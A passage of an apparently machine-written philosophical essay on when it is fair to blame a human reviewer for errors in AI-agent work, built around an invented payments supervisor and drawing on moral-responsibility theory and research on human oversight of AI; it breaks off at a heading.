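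### Is the blame misplaced or only incomplete?

Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, and writes that the actions of the staff at Three Mile Island undoubtedly helped to cause the accident and made it worse. Her claim that people misattribute responsibility could mean that the operators deserve only part of the blame while others escape their share, or that the operators deserve none.

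Showing that an accident wouldn't have happened without the operator's mistake doesn't settle who is to blame, because that mistake is only the last of several causes and the easiest to see. The Air France crash might well also have been avoided if Airbus had pressed airlines to fit a more ice-resistant sensor, which it had offered as an option since 1996, according to Fear of Landing.

A better test is whether a competent person with the same training, instruments and time would have done the same. At Three Mile Island, such a person might well have trusted the reading that the tank was full and shut off the pumps. Blaming the operators for that decision seems misplaced, unless their training should have taught them to doubt the reading.

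The Air France case is harder to judge. Fear of Landing counts nine similar incidents at the airline between May 2008 and March 2009, and those crews evidently survived. This suggests that pilots could cope with the failure, which counts against the two copilots. But seven of the nine incidents also set off stall warnings, and the airline still didn't train its crews for them. On this evidence, Air France seems to share the blame with the copilots, though how much the copilots deserve is unclear.

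The judges were more generous to the pilots. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), they didn't rule out pilot error, but the presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against them". To convict the companies, the court had to find that their negligence contributed to the deaths. It didn't need to find the pilots blameless, and they were not on trial. The pilots' union welcomed the verdict. Fear of Landing agreed that the crew were not solely to blame, but doubted that blaming someone else would make flying safer. It also worried that manufacturers might now share less with investigators.

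### How far does the evidence reach?

Elish's article rests on a few famous accidents and a selection of headlines, mostly American. She doesn't measure how often the press blames operators, and her cases would be a poor sample for estimating it. She also limits her claim, calling the concept a provocation and saying that not every complex automated system has a moral crumple zone.

The official reports are mixed evidence, since both the presidential commission and the BEA described problems beyond the operators. Elish and Hwang give an older example that is stronger evidence. After both engines of a Lockheed airliner failed in 1934, investigators gave pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot hadn't tried the right fuel tank. They knew that the fuel gauge hadn't worked properly and that supervisors had never established how much fuel the plane used.

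Accident statistics provide weaker support. American investigators attributed most airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to the crew. But flying was becoming safer over those years, and if equipment becomes more reliable, human error will account for a larger share of the remaining accidents even if crews are no worse.

The Paris verdict supports Elish's view that operators can take blame that belongs partly to others. It also shows that a later inquiry can shift the blame, although this one took 17 years and required recovering the flight recorders from the ocean floor. Few organizations would put that much effort into investigating a $30,000 loss. A forged invoice is also unlikely to make the news, so a crumple zone in an office would probably form through an internal investigation.

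### Building one into the chart

An organization can decide who will take the blame before anything goes wrong, just as a car's crumple zone is built in before any crash. Elish describes a 2015 proposal by the carmaker Tesla under which a self-driving car would change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by pressing the turn signal. The decision would count as the driver's whether or not the driver had checked the road carefully first.

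The supervisor's A works in the same way. Suppose the agent has instructions to prepare payment for any invoice that matches a purchase order, and the forged invoice matches a real one. The agent prepares the payment, and the supervisor approves it after 21 seconds. An investigator later finds that the agent followed its instructions and that the chart gives the supervisor the power to refuse. The approval is the only human action in the log, so the supervisor can look like the only part of the process that failed, even if everyone tells the truth.

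Assigning the R to the agent doesn't protect the supervisor either. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that chains of accountability assume someone who persists over time and bears responsibility for their choices, so they transfer poorly to AI agents. If the investigator starts with the R and finds only software, the next name on the row is the supervisor's. Kroll and colleagues see a similar pattern across AI safety, where many approaches end up passing responsibility to front-line developers and end users.

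Elish told MIT Technology Review that regulators should consider whether a system sets up its human operators to fail, and whether the role it gives them is reasonable. The company could ask this about the supervisor today, before any accident, because the answer depends on the 1,200 payments and the 420 minutes. To assign blame fairly, it would also have to look at what the supervisor did. If they knew that proper checks had become impossible and kept approving payments without telling anyone, some of the blame might be fair. If they had warned the treasurer and been told to keep up, most of the blame would belong elsewhere.

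## What must a person control and know before blame is fair?

Whether the supervisor deserves blame for the forged invoice depends on what they could control and what they knew. More than 2,300 years ago, Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deserve pardon, and sometimes pity, for what they do under compulsion or out of ignorance. In his view, an act is compelled if its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries somebody away. He thought ignorance excuses an act if it concerns the particular circumstances, as when a man means only to show how a catapult works and lets it go off.

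Modern philosophers call these the control condition and the epistemic (knowledge) condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually hold that a person is open to praise or blame for an action if and only if the person meets both.

### Could the supervisor have done otherwise?

Many philosophers have held that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes being able to do something from its merely being possible. Somebody who doesn't know the combination of a safe might open it by luck, but they aren't able to open it in the ordinary sense. Every payment comes with a working "reject" button, so the supervisor could similarly have rejected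 the forged invoice. But 21 seconds didn't give them time to find out that it was forged, so they couldn't have rejected it for that reason.

They could have spent four minutes checking that invoice, but at that rate they had time to check only 105 of the 1,200 payments. If they had picked payments at random, the forgery would have had about a 9% chance of being properly checked. They could also have refused to approve anything they hadn't checked, but that would have delayed most of the day's payments and led many suppliers to call.

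It is unclear how far an alternative counts when choosing it would have bad consequences for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who gives his wallet to a mugger who has threatened to kill him. He controlled his own arm, so in one sense he could have refused, but in another he couldn't, because any reasonable person values their life more than their wallet. Threats range from mild to overwhelming, with no obvious place to draw the line. Aristotle had the same difficulty with sailors who throw cargo overboard in a storm. He thought they acted more or less voluntarily, and reserved pardon for people under pressure that "overstrains human nature". The pressure from an irritated treasurer is much weaker than that. A threat of dismissal is more serious, and seems to reduce the blame even if it doesn't remove it.

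### Frankfurt's objection

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that people can be responsible even if they could not have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will make him do it anyway. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt proposed the narrower principle that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

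One reply is that Jones still had a very small alternative, because Black had to detect some early sign of what Jones would decide, and it was up to Jones whether to give that sign. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a course text, calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, thinks so slight an alternative cannot be what makes Jones responsible, and compares trying to base responsibility on it to getting gold from straw.

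A person without a working veto can still deserve blame. At the invented company, suppose the "reject" button has broken without anyone noticing, so every payment goes to the bank whatever the supervisor clicks. The supervisor recognizes the forged invoice as a friend's work and approves it in return for a share of the $30,000. It is a poor excuse that the money would have gone out anyway. The supervisor could still have clicked "reject", though, which is a kind of "flicker of freedom".

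Frankfurt's narrower principle also limits the excuse that there wasn't enough time. It excuses a supervisor who would have checked the invoice if there had been fewer to check, but not one who was watching football and wouldn't have opened it even with an hour to spare. The workload is the same in both cases, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as whether the supervisor used the full four minutes per payment back when clerks prepared 100 payments a day.

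### Responding to reasons

If responsibility doesn't require alternatives, it must require some other kind of control. Fischer and Mark Ravizza call it guidance control. A person has it over an action if the mechanism that produces the action, roughly a way of making decisions, is the person's own and responds moderately well to reasons.

*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains the second part with the example of buying a concert ticket for $50. Your way of deciding is receptive to reasons if you would have recognized a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy. The reasons you recognize must also form a sensible pattern, so if you would see $5 million as too much, you must also see $6 million as too much. Your way of deciding is reactive to reasons if there is at least one situation in which you would recognize a reason not to buy and act on it.

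A 21-second look is also a way of deciding, and it responds to many reasons. The supervisor would presumably stop an invoice for $30 million, or one from a supplier with an absurd name. But a look that short doesn't catch a careful forgery. By Fischer and Ravizza's definition, the supervisor seems to have had enough control over the forged payment, which is hard to accept.

Todd and Tognazzini raise a similar objection. They imagine Tony, who can see that causing pain is a reason not to slap anybody except you. Tony responds to reasons well enough to meet the definition, but it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you when he cannot recognize the reason against it. One repair they consider requires that the person could have recognized the reason that actually applied. The supervisor would then have control over crude fakes but not over this one. The repair also brings control closer to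 knowledge, which some philosophers count as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. For Fischer, people make it their own by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who deliberately settles an important matter by tossing a coin and then cannot blame the coin. A supervisor who decided alone to approve anything that looked familiar is in the same position. If the company set the pace, it is at least partly responsible for the quick look.

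### What the supervisor has to know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the epistemic condition with another example. John presses a button on the wall of a fitness center and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. John plausibly has to be aware of four things before he deserves blame.

John has to know what he is doing. If he took the button for a light switch, he didn't know that he was starting a treadmill. The supervisor knew that they were approving a payment but not that they were sending $30,000 to a stranger. John must also be aware of the act's moral significance. Some philosophers think this means he must believe that the act is wrong. Others think he only needs to know the facts that make it wrong, such as that Mary will get hurt. The supervisor had neither kind of awareness about this invoice.

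The third requirement is foreseeing the consequences. Some philosophers think John must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think he need only have foreseen that someone might get hurt. The disagreement matters a lot for the supervisor, who could not have foreseen this particular loss. But anyone who approves 1,200 payments a day at a glance can foresee that a bad one will eventually get through.

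Finally, John may need to believe that he had an acceptable alternative, though philosophers disagree about this too. If this belief is required, a supervisor who thought the rules forbade refusing payments would have an excuse, even if the matrix gave them a veto that nobody had explained.

So the supervisor didn't know the invoice was forged, but may have known that payments were being approved without checks. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can deserve blame for going ahead when they are unsure whether an action is permissible, because the risk of harm calls for restraint. On that view, the supervisor might deserve blame for knowingly approving payments unchecked, which is a lesser fault than deliberately paying a forger.

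### Ignorance that is the person's own fault

Aristotle mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalty for offenses committed while drunk, because the offender had the power not to get drunk. They also punished people whose ignorance came from carelessness. Philosophers now call this culpable ignorance. It typically starts with a "benighting act", Holly Smith's term for an act or omission that leaves a person without the knowledge they need later. For example, John might have thrown away, unread, the instruction booklet he got when he started the job.

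Tracing means working back from the harm to the earlier fault. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but the blame traces back to their decision to drink when they knew they would be driving.

Suppose the company ran a training session on how forgers copy a genuine purchase order number and change the bank details. A supervisor who skipped it for no good reason may be to blame for not knowing where to look. Suppose instead that the supervisor attended, but the payment screen shows only the agent's summary, and nobody gives them the invoice or the supplier's bank record. They know just as little, but the fault lies with whoever designed the screen. The supervisor might share the fault if they could easily have asked for the documents but never did.

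Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case from aviation. Pilots should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they may have to do. If a pilot fails to check and then cannot avoid a collision, the blame can trace back to that failure. But the pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and sometimes the blame traces back to them. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. A supervisor should likewise ask what the agent does and doesn't verify, and the company should be able to answer.

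### How far back does the blame go?

Tracing leads to a difficulty. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have each argued that people rarely deserve blame for what they do in ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance deserve blame for it only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. People cannot simply choose what to believe, so they are to blame for their ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
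3. They are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew it was wrong, or if they were to blame for not knowing.
4. The search therefore continues until it reaches an act that the person knew, all things considered, they should not do.

Acting against your own better judgment is called akrasia, or weakness of will. Rosen concluded that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". Such acts may be uncommon, and outsiders can rarely tell whether one took place, so on this view most blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unjustified.

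The argument has some force in an office. An hour-long training session would put a supervisor about 170 payments behind at the current pace. Suppose they skip it because they sincerely think the backlog matters more. They didn't act against their own judgment, so according to Rosen and Zimmerman they are not to blame for skipping it, for what they failed to learn or for the payment.

William FitzPatrick replied that people can be to blame for their ignorance even if they didn't realize they were doing anything wrong. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick argues that Potter is to blame for this ignorance if he had the ability and opportunity to know better but failed to because of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. By this standard, a supervisor who skipped the training because they thought they had nothing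 to learn would be to blame, but the one with the backlog might not be.

Neil Levy objected that Potter doesn't regard his vices as vices. From his own point of view he has no reason to change, so Levy thinks it unreasonable to expect him to. The objection is serious when the ignorance concerns a whole moral outlook, but it seems weaker when a supervisor has missed a training session. The employer has told the supervisor to attend, and even an arrogant supervisor can recognize that as a reason. FitzPatrick's reply is therefore more convincing for reviewers than for Potter.

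### Control with a machine in the middle

Fischer, Frankfurt and Aristotle were mostly concerned with one person's own actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended guidance control to actions that people carry out through machines, in order to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In their view, a person's presence in the process isn't enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They set two necessary conditions for such control.

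The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or the facts changed. An image classifier failed this condition by using snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The payment agent has the same weakness if it pays whatever matches a purchase order. The company wants to pay what it owes, and a match is only a sign that it owes the money.

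Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal reasons, such as the plans and values behind it. An agent that prepares today's matching invoices correctly may still miss the distal reason for having the controls at all. Reviewing every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so they want people to exercise much of their control in advance. People would set the agent's rules and limits and decide when it must call for a human. Afterwards they would inspect what it did and revise the rules. (Baum and colleagues also give these people a duty to answer that doesn't depend on fault, which is a separate matter from blame.)

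The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. A developer might know that the agent never verifies bank details but regard payments as the supervisor's responsibility, while the supervisor accepts that responsibility but believes the agent verifies the details. Both may be conscientious, but neither meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

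This account is more useful for judging a whole system than for judging one entry in a responsibility matrix, because the person with the understanding can be anybody in the chain. The payments could be under meaningful human control thanks to a careful developer, even though the A belongs to a supervisor who controls very little.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the person who does the overseeing. That person is effective only if they meet four conditions:

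- Causal power: they can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation and what to do about it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or numb with boredom.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control together as equivalent to moral responsibility. They also distinguish a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from a real but unattractive option. A few seconds may be too little time for epistemic access, and in extreme cases time pressure also removes causal power, because the chance to act disappears before the person can click. The supervisor has causal power and probably good intentions, but lacks the epistemic access to detect careful forgeries, and their self-control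 is doubtful by the nine-hundredth payment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that more satisfying work might make fitting intentions more likely.

Having a choice on the screen can make people feel responsible even when it doesn't help them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone go through ten emergencies. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action, and an AI system left them six, four, two or one to choose from. Those with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, but people with two, four or six did not differ significantly. Everyone could also reject all the actions, though people did so in under 2% of cases.

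In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People who had had a choice still felt more responsible afterwards than those who had not, which may be partly because they had made more mistakes in the earlier rounds. The participants were not experts, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. But the experiment suggests that giving the supervisor two buttons might be enough to make them feel guilty about a payment they had no means of judging.

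### A test for an A

A truthful assignment requires authority, time, information and skill. The philosophical accounts support that list and suggest two additions, practical ability and freedom from penalty. That gives six questions to ask about anyone with an A:

1. Authority: do the rules allow this person to change or stop the result?
2. Practical ability: does a refusal really stop it, and is the person alert enough to refuse?
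3. Time: can they check each item properly at the actual volume of work?
4. Information: can they see the source documents, and any doubts about them, as well as the conclusion?
5. Competence: would they recognize the errors that matter?
6. Freedom from penalty: can they refuse for a good reason without putting their pay, standing or job at risk?

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, explains why the fourth question mentions doubts. An analyst might write, with moderate confidence, that one option is best if demand holds up and a certain supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarizing, the executive reads that this option is optimal. Everyone along the way may have done a reasonable job, but the executive no longer has the grounds to judge the decision before approving it. Hill therefore thinks authorization takes more than a signature.

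The sixth question covers small deterrents as well as threats. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. They treat competence as part of the other conditions because it consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it. Here it gets its own question because an organization can fix it separately, by training people or choosing different ones. The list omits fitting intentions because the organization cannot simply supply them. If a reviewer has all six things and doesn't bother to look, the assignment is accurate and the reviewer is at fault.

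The table applies the test to the supervisor and two other hypothetical reviewers. The caseworker reviews 14 refusals of disability benefits a day, all drafted by an AI system. The hospital pharmacist reviews 40 AI-prepared prescriptions a day.

| | Payments supervisor | Benefits caseworker | Hospital pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practical ability | Partly: the button works, but attention fades | Yes | Yes |
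| Time | No: 21 seconds each | Yes: 30 minutes each | Yes: 10 minutes each |
| Information | Yes, for anyone with time to open the files | No: only the AI's summary | Yes: full patient records |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from penalty | No: the treasurer has said to keep up or leave | Partly: every override needs a report | Yes |

The supervisor's "accountable" (A) label in the matrix is false, mainly because they had too little time to check the work properly. They could still deserve blame for taking a bribe or for hiding that proper checks had stopped.

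The caseworker has plenty of time but sees only a summary of the claim. Suppose they approve a refusal because the summary left out a doctor's letter. More time with the summary would not have helped, so the blame belongs mostly to whoever decided what the caseworker sees.

The pharmacist passes every part of the test. One afternoon they approve a tenfold overdose without opening the patient's record, because they are on the phone to a friend. The AI made the first mistake, but blaming the pharmacist is fair because they had the time and skill to catch it and knew they were supposed to look. Even Rosen and Zimmerman could probably agree, provided the pharmacist realized at the time that they shouldn't be doing this. Passing the test doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy, though. A pharmacist who read the whole record and missed an error that no competent colleague would have spotted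 also passes, but doesn't deserve blame.

The answers in the table are simpler than real ones would be, because control and knowledge come in degrees. If the agent prepared 300 payments a day instead of 1,200, the supervisor would have 84 seconds for each. They would probably catch more forgeries, but it would be odd to claim that blame becomes fair at exactly that point. (Measuring the six things is a task of its own.)

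The answers also depend on the error. A competent supervisor can notice in 21 seconds that a $400 order has produced a $40,000 invoice, and may deserve some blame for missing it. The same supervisor might miss a very good forgery even with four minutes to check. So the same A can be true for one kind of mistake and false for another. Blame can also be partial or shared. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, so a treasurer who set an impossible pace can share the blame with a supervisor who had stopped looking.

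## Can a person fairly answer for work they could not control?

Blaming the supervisor for the forged invoice would be unfair if they had no time to check it and no way of knowing it was forged. The company could accept this and still want the supervisor's name on the row, because somebody has to explain the lost $30,000. People in charge often answer for things they didn't do. A minister faces parliament over a mistake by an official they have never met, a ship's captain answers for a collision that happened while they were asleep, and a chief executive may resign over a fraud in a distant branch.

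At its strongest, the case for naming a person anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will sometimes cause harm that is nobody's fault.
2. The people affected still deserve an explanation from a person.
3. Unless an organization names someone in advance, nobody will take precautions.
4. Ministers, captains and chief executives already answer for work they didn't personally control, and most people accept this.
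5. So an organization may fairly make a person answer for an AI system's work, even if that person couldn't control it.

Much of this is true, but the conclusion is ambiguous because "a person" could mean someone with power over the system or anyone whose job title can be entered in the matrix.

### Can harm be nobody's fault?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it can. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. The manual transfers control to the operator by explaining what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

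A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it.

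The payment agent may not learn while in use, but Matthias also thought people couldn't supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has more information than they do. He considered having an expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and he pointed out that nobody would need the system if an expert were available. The invented company does have an expert, but that expert is available for only 21 seconds at a time.

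Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that large organizations produced such gaps long before machines could learn. The table applies the four gaps to the invented company and, for public accountability, to a benefits office.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What naming the reviewer does |
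|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Everyone involved in the forged payment has a good excuse | Makes it easier to blame the reviewer unfairly |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | The supervisor can't tell a colleague why the agent marked an invoice "pay" | Little, unless the reviewer can find out |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | The office can't explain a refusal because a contractor built the system | Gives the citizen someone to ask, who may not know |
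| Active responsibility | People who see a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfill it | Everyone assumes that somebody else verifies bank details | Assigns a duty without the means to fulfill it |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about culpability gaps partly because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

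Other writers doubt that AI creates a new problem. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI will cause some harm for which nobody is to blame. They argue that bridges also occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault, and that society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is still in dispute.

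Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, deny that AI has to create responsibility gaps. They call arrangements in which responsibility is lost "ethics sinks", and blame them on decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it. They want people to see any institution that allows such sinks as plainly negligent. According to *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), some scholars think moral institutions are flexible enough to cope with new machines, and so doubt that the gaps exist.

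Schmitz and Bryson's argument fits the invented company well. Somebody decided that one supervisor would approve 1,200 payments a day, so a loss that looks like nobody's fault may well be the fault of whoever made that decision. Still, even if better design could prevent a gap in responsibility, the gap exists until somebody improves the design. Even a company with plenty of reviewers could pay out on an excellent forgery without anyone having done anything wrong. Harm can therefore occur without anyone being at fault, but probably less often than it seems.

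### What does answering involve?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information isn't enough for accountability, because no forum is questioning the actor. An official may have to answer to several forums that judge by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

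Having to answer for work can harm even someone who turns out to be blameless. Bovens counts merely having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a possible consequence.

The actor also explains their *own* conduct. The supervisor can describe what they did in the 21 seconds, but probably can't explain why the company bought the agent or why nobody gave it access to bank records. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) similarly argues that the public doesn't get the answers it is entitled to from government if only the end users have to respond and others with equally important responsibilities don't. The supervisor is therefore a poor choice for the A if that role is meant to produce an explanation.

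The supervisor may still feel answerable for the loss. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and although people will try to comfort him, they would find it strange if he got over it too easily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. A blameless person can feel it, so a supervisor's distress about the forged invoice isn't evidence of guilt.

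People can also take responsibility voluntarily. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* cites the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens, who argue that supervisors and users should take responsibility for deploying such systems, particularly in the military. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept it in advance. This may reassure victims that somebody will deal with their complaint. But a supervisor has to accept this responsibility personally, so a company can't do it for them by entering a letter in a responsibility matrix.

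### Does a name make anyone more careful?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. He observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Naming one responsible person in advance looks like a simple solution.

Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can deal with many hands:

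- Corporate: it holds the organization itself to account.
- Hierarchical: it calls the person at the top, who takes all the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private.
- Collective: it picks any member to answer for the whole.
- Individual: it judges each person by what they contributed.

When a forum imposes penalties, Bovens considers the individual approach morally the best because it judges people by what they did, not by their formal position. An A in a responsibility matrix resembles the hierarchical approach, since one role answers for everyone who worked on the task. But the company applies that approach to somebody near the bottom of the hierarchy when it gives the A to the supervisor.

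This also makes the A less useful as an incentive. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if organizations try to hold individuals responsible for outcomes they couldn't have prevented, either the penalty is unfair or people "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. Either way, the incentives are less likely to work. Threatening to fire a supervisor over the next forgery doesn't give them more time in the day. The same threat might persuade the treasurer to hire eleven more supervisors or limit the number of payments.

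Thompson rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone. He also thinks executives can be responsible for mistakes they didn't specifically foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, a strong incentive to finish quickly makes people more likely to neglect safety. So the treasurer can't avoid responsibility just by saying they had never heard of this invoice.

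He proposes that organizations appoint people to monitor their own structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when it is likely to cause harm. These overseers need both knowledge and independence, which can conflict because insiders often know the most. If they neglect the job and a disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed to it. So naming someone can lead to precautions, if that person is able to take them.

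### What ministers and captains control

Role responsibility, one of the kinds Hart distinguished, covers the duties that come with a distinctive place in an organization. Hart's example was a ship's captain, who is responsible for the safety of the passengers and crew. The captain has this responsibility from the start of the voyage, whether or not anything goes wrong. Anyone marked A has a similar responsibility as soon as the chart takes effect.

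But a captain's role also comes with powers. The captain who was asleep during the collision had set the course, chosen who would keep watch and left orders about when to be woken. A chief executive who knew nothing about a fraud in a distant branch could have paid for better audits there. Neither controlled the event itself, but both had a good deal of control over the conditions that made it more or less likely.

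A minister who took over a department last week may have had no chance to prevent a mistake made there. It still seems reasonable for the minister to explain the mistake to parliament and correct it, because nobody else has the authority to do both. But forcing the minister to resign seems unfair, and Bovens notes that hierarchical accountability often raises moral objections when the penalty doesn't match what the person did.

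The supervisor has neither the captain's control beforehand nor the minister's power to put things right. These precedents support naming someone like the invented company's treasurer as the accountable person, since the treasurer chose the agent, the number of payments and the approval limits.

### Setting the rules before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues develop this idea for AI agents. In their main example, an agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour for the leader of a research group. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have wanted this, but could not see the problem from any single refusal.

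Checking only broad patterns may reveal such a problem too late. The advance control that Baum and colleagues propose, which they call anticipatory oversight, therefore starts with a written "normative agenda". It covers four things:

- the purposes of the work and which ones matter most
- what the agent may and may not do
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
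- the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a person, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a worrying trend

The treasurer might write that the agent's job is to pay what the company owes, that it may never pay into a newly changed bank account, and that it must stop once 105 payments are waiting for the supervisor.

Baum and colleagues say the system must let people express their reasons in it, compare what the agent did with those reasons, and make changes that take effect promptly. The researchers think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems fall short. If a high-risk agent can't meet these requirements, they would rather postpone its use than relax the requirements.

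### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the agenda also owes "strict moral answerability" for the results. Their reasoning has several steps:

1. A role can give someone a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm.
2. For a person who puts an agent to work, fulfilling that duty consists of setting its agenda, inspecting what it does and revising the agenda.
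3. What people answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand, a principle from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff.
4. So if harm of that kind occurs, the person must answer for it, even if they did everything right.

The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where some offenses require no intention, recklessness or negligence. Here, though, the person owes an explanation but doesn't automatically deserve blame. The research leader might justify the refusals by showing that they were right, or excuse herself by admitting that the agenda was flawed but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She may deserve blame only if she can do neither. The students whose interests the agenda was supposed to protect are entitled to demand the explanation, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions.

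The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which they don't have if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues borrow a reply from an earlier article by their co-author Kiener. The leader may have had no chance to stop a particular message, but she did have an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. This reply is convincing as long as the earlier chance was real, but it doesn't answer Shoemaker's objection for a person who had neither chance.

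Who answers for harm depends on what went wrong. If the agenda was reasonable and harm occurred anyway, the person who set it answers for the harm but is not to blame. If they wrote the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results, they may deserve blame. If the system failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider has to answer.

More than one person may have to answer in full for the same harm, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Baum and colleagues therefore expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a responsibility gap. They leave legal liability and compensation as separate questions.

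Their account covers one person in charge of one or more agents. They set aside cases where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or an institution is in charge. This is a serious limitation, since in many companies a treasurer, a technology team and a vendor would set the limits together.

### Luck and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method could create an illusion of control. A company might produce an impressive agenda, hold regular inspections and file the reports without changing what the agent does. They argue that their requirements make such "oversight theatre" easier to recognize, but concede that the method does not prevent it.

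Baum and colleagues also discuss moral luck, the problem that people seem to deserve different judgments because of things they didn't control. Suppose treasurers at two companies write identical rules with equal care, and a forger happens to find the rules' one weakness at only one of the companies. Baum and colleagues reply that both treasurers were answerable from the start for whatever fell within their roles. Luck can affect whether an answer ends in a justification, an excuse or blame, but Baum and colleagues think that distinguishing a real fault from an innocent failure to anticipate something can deal with that.

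The reply works in principle, but in practice only the unlucky treasurer will have to face the board, which is already a consequence by Bovens's account. Baum and colleagues add that accepting some luck is part of having a role. This seems fair for a treasurer who could have reduced the risk by tightening the limits, but it is much harder to accept for a supervisor who could do little except hope that no forgery arrived.

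### Who should have the A?

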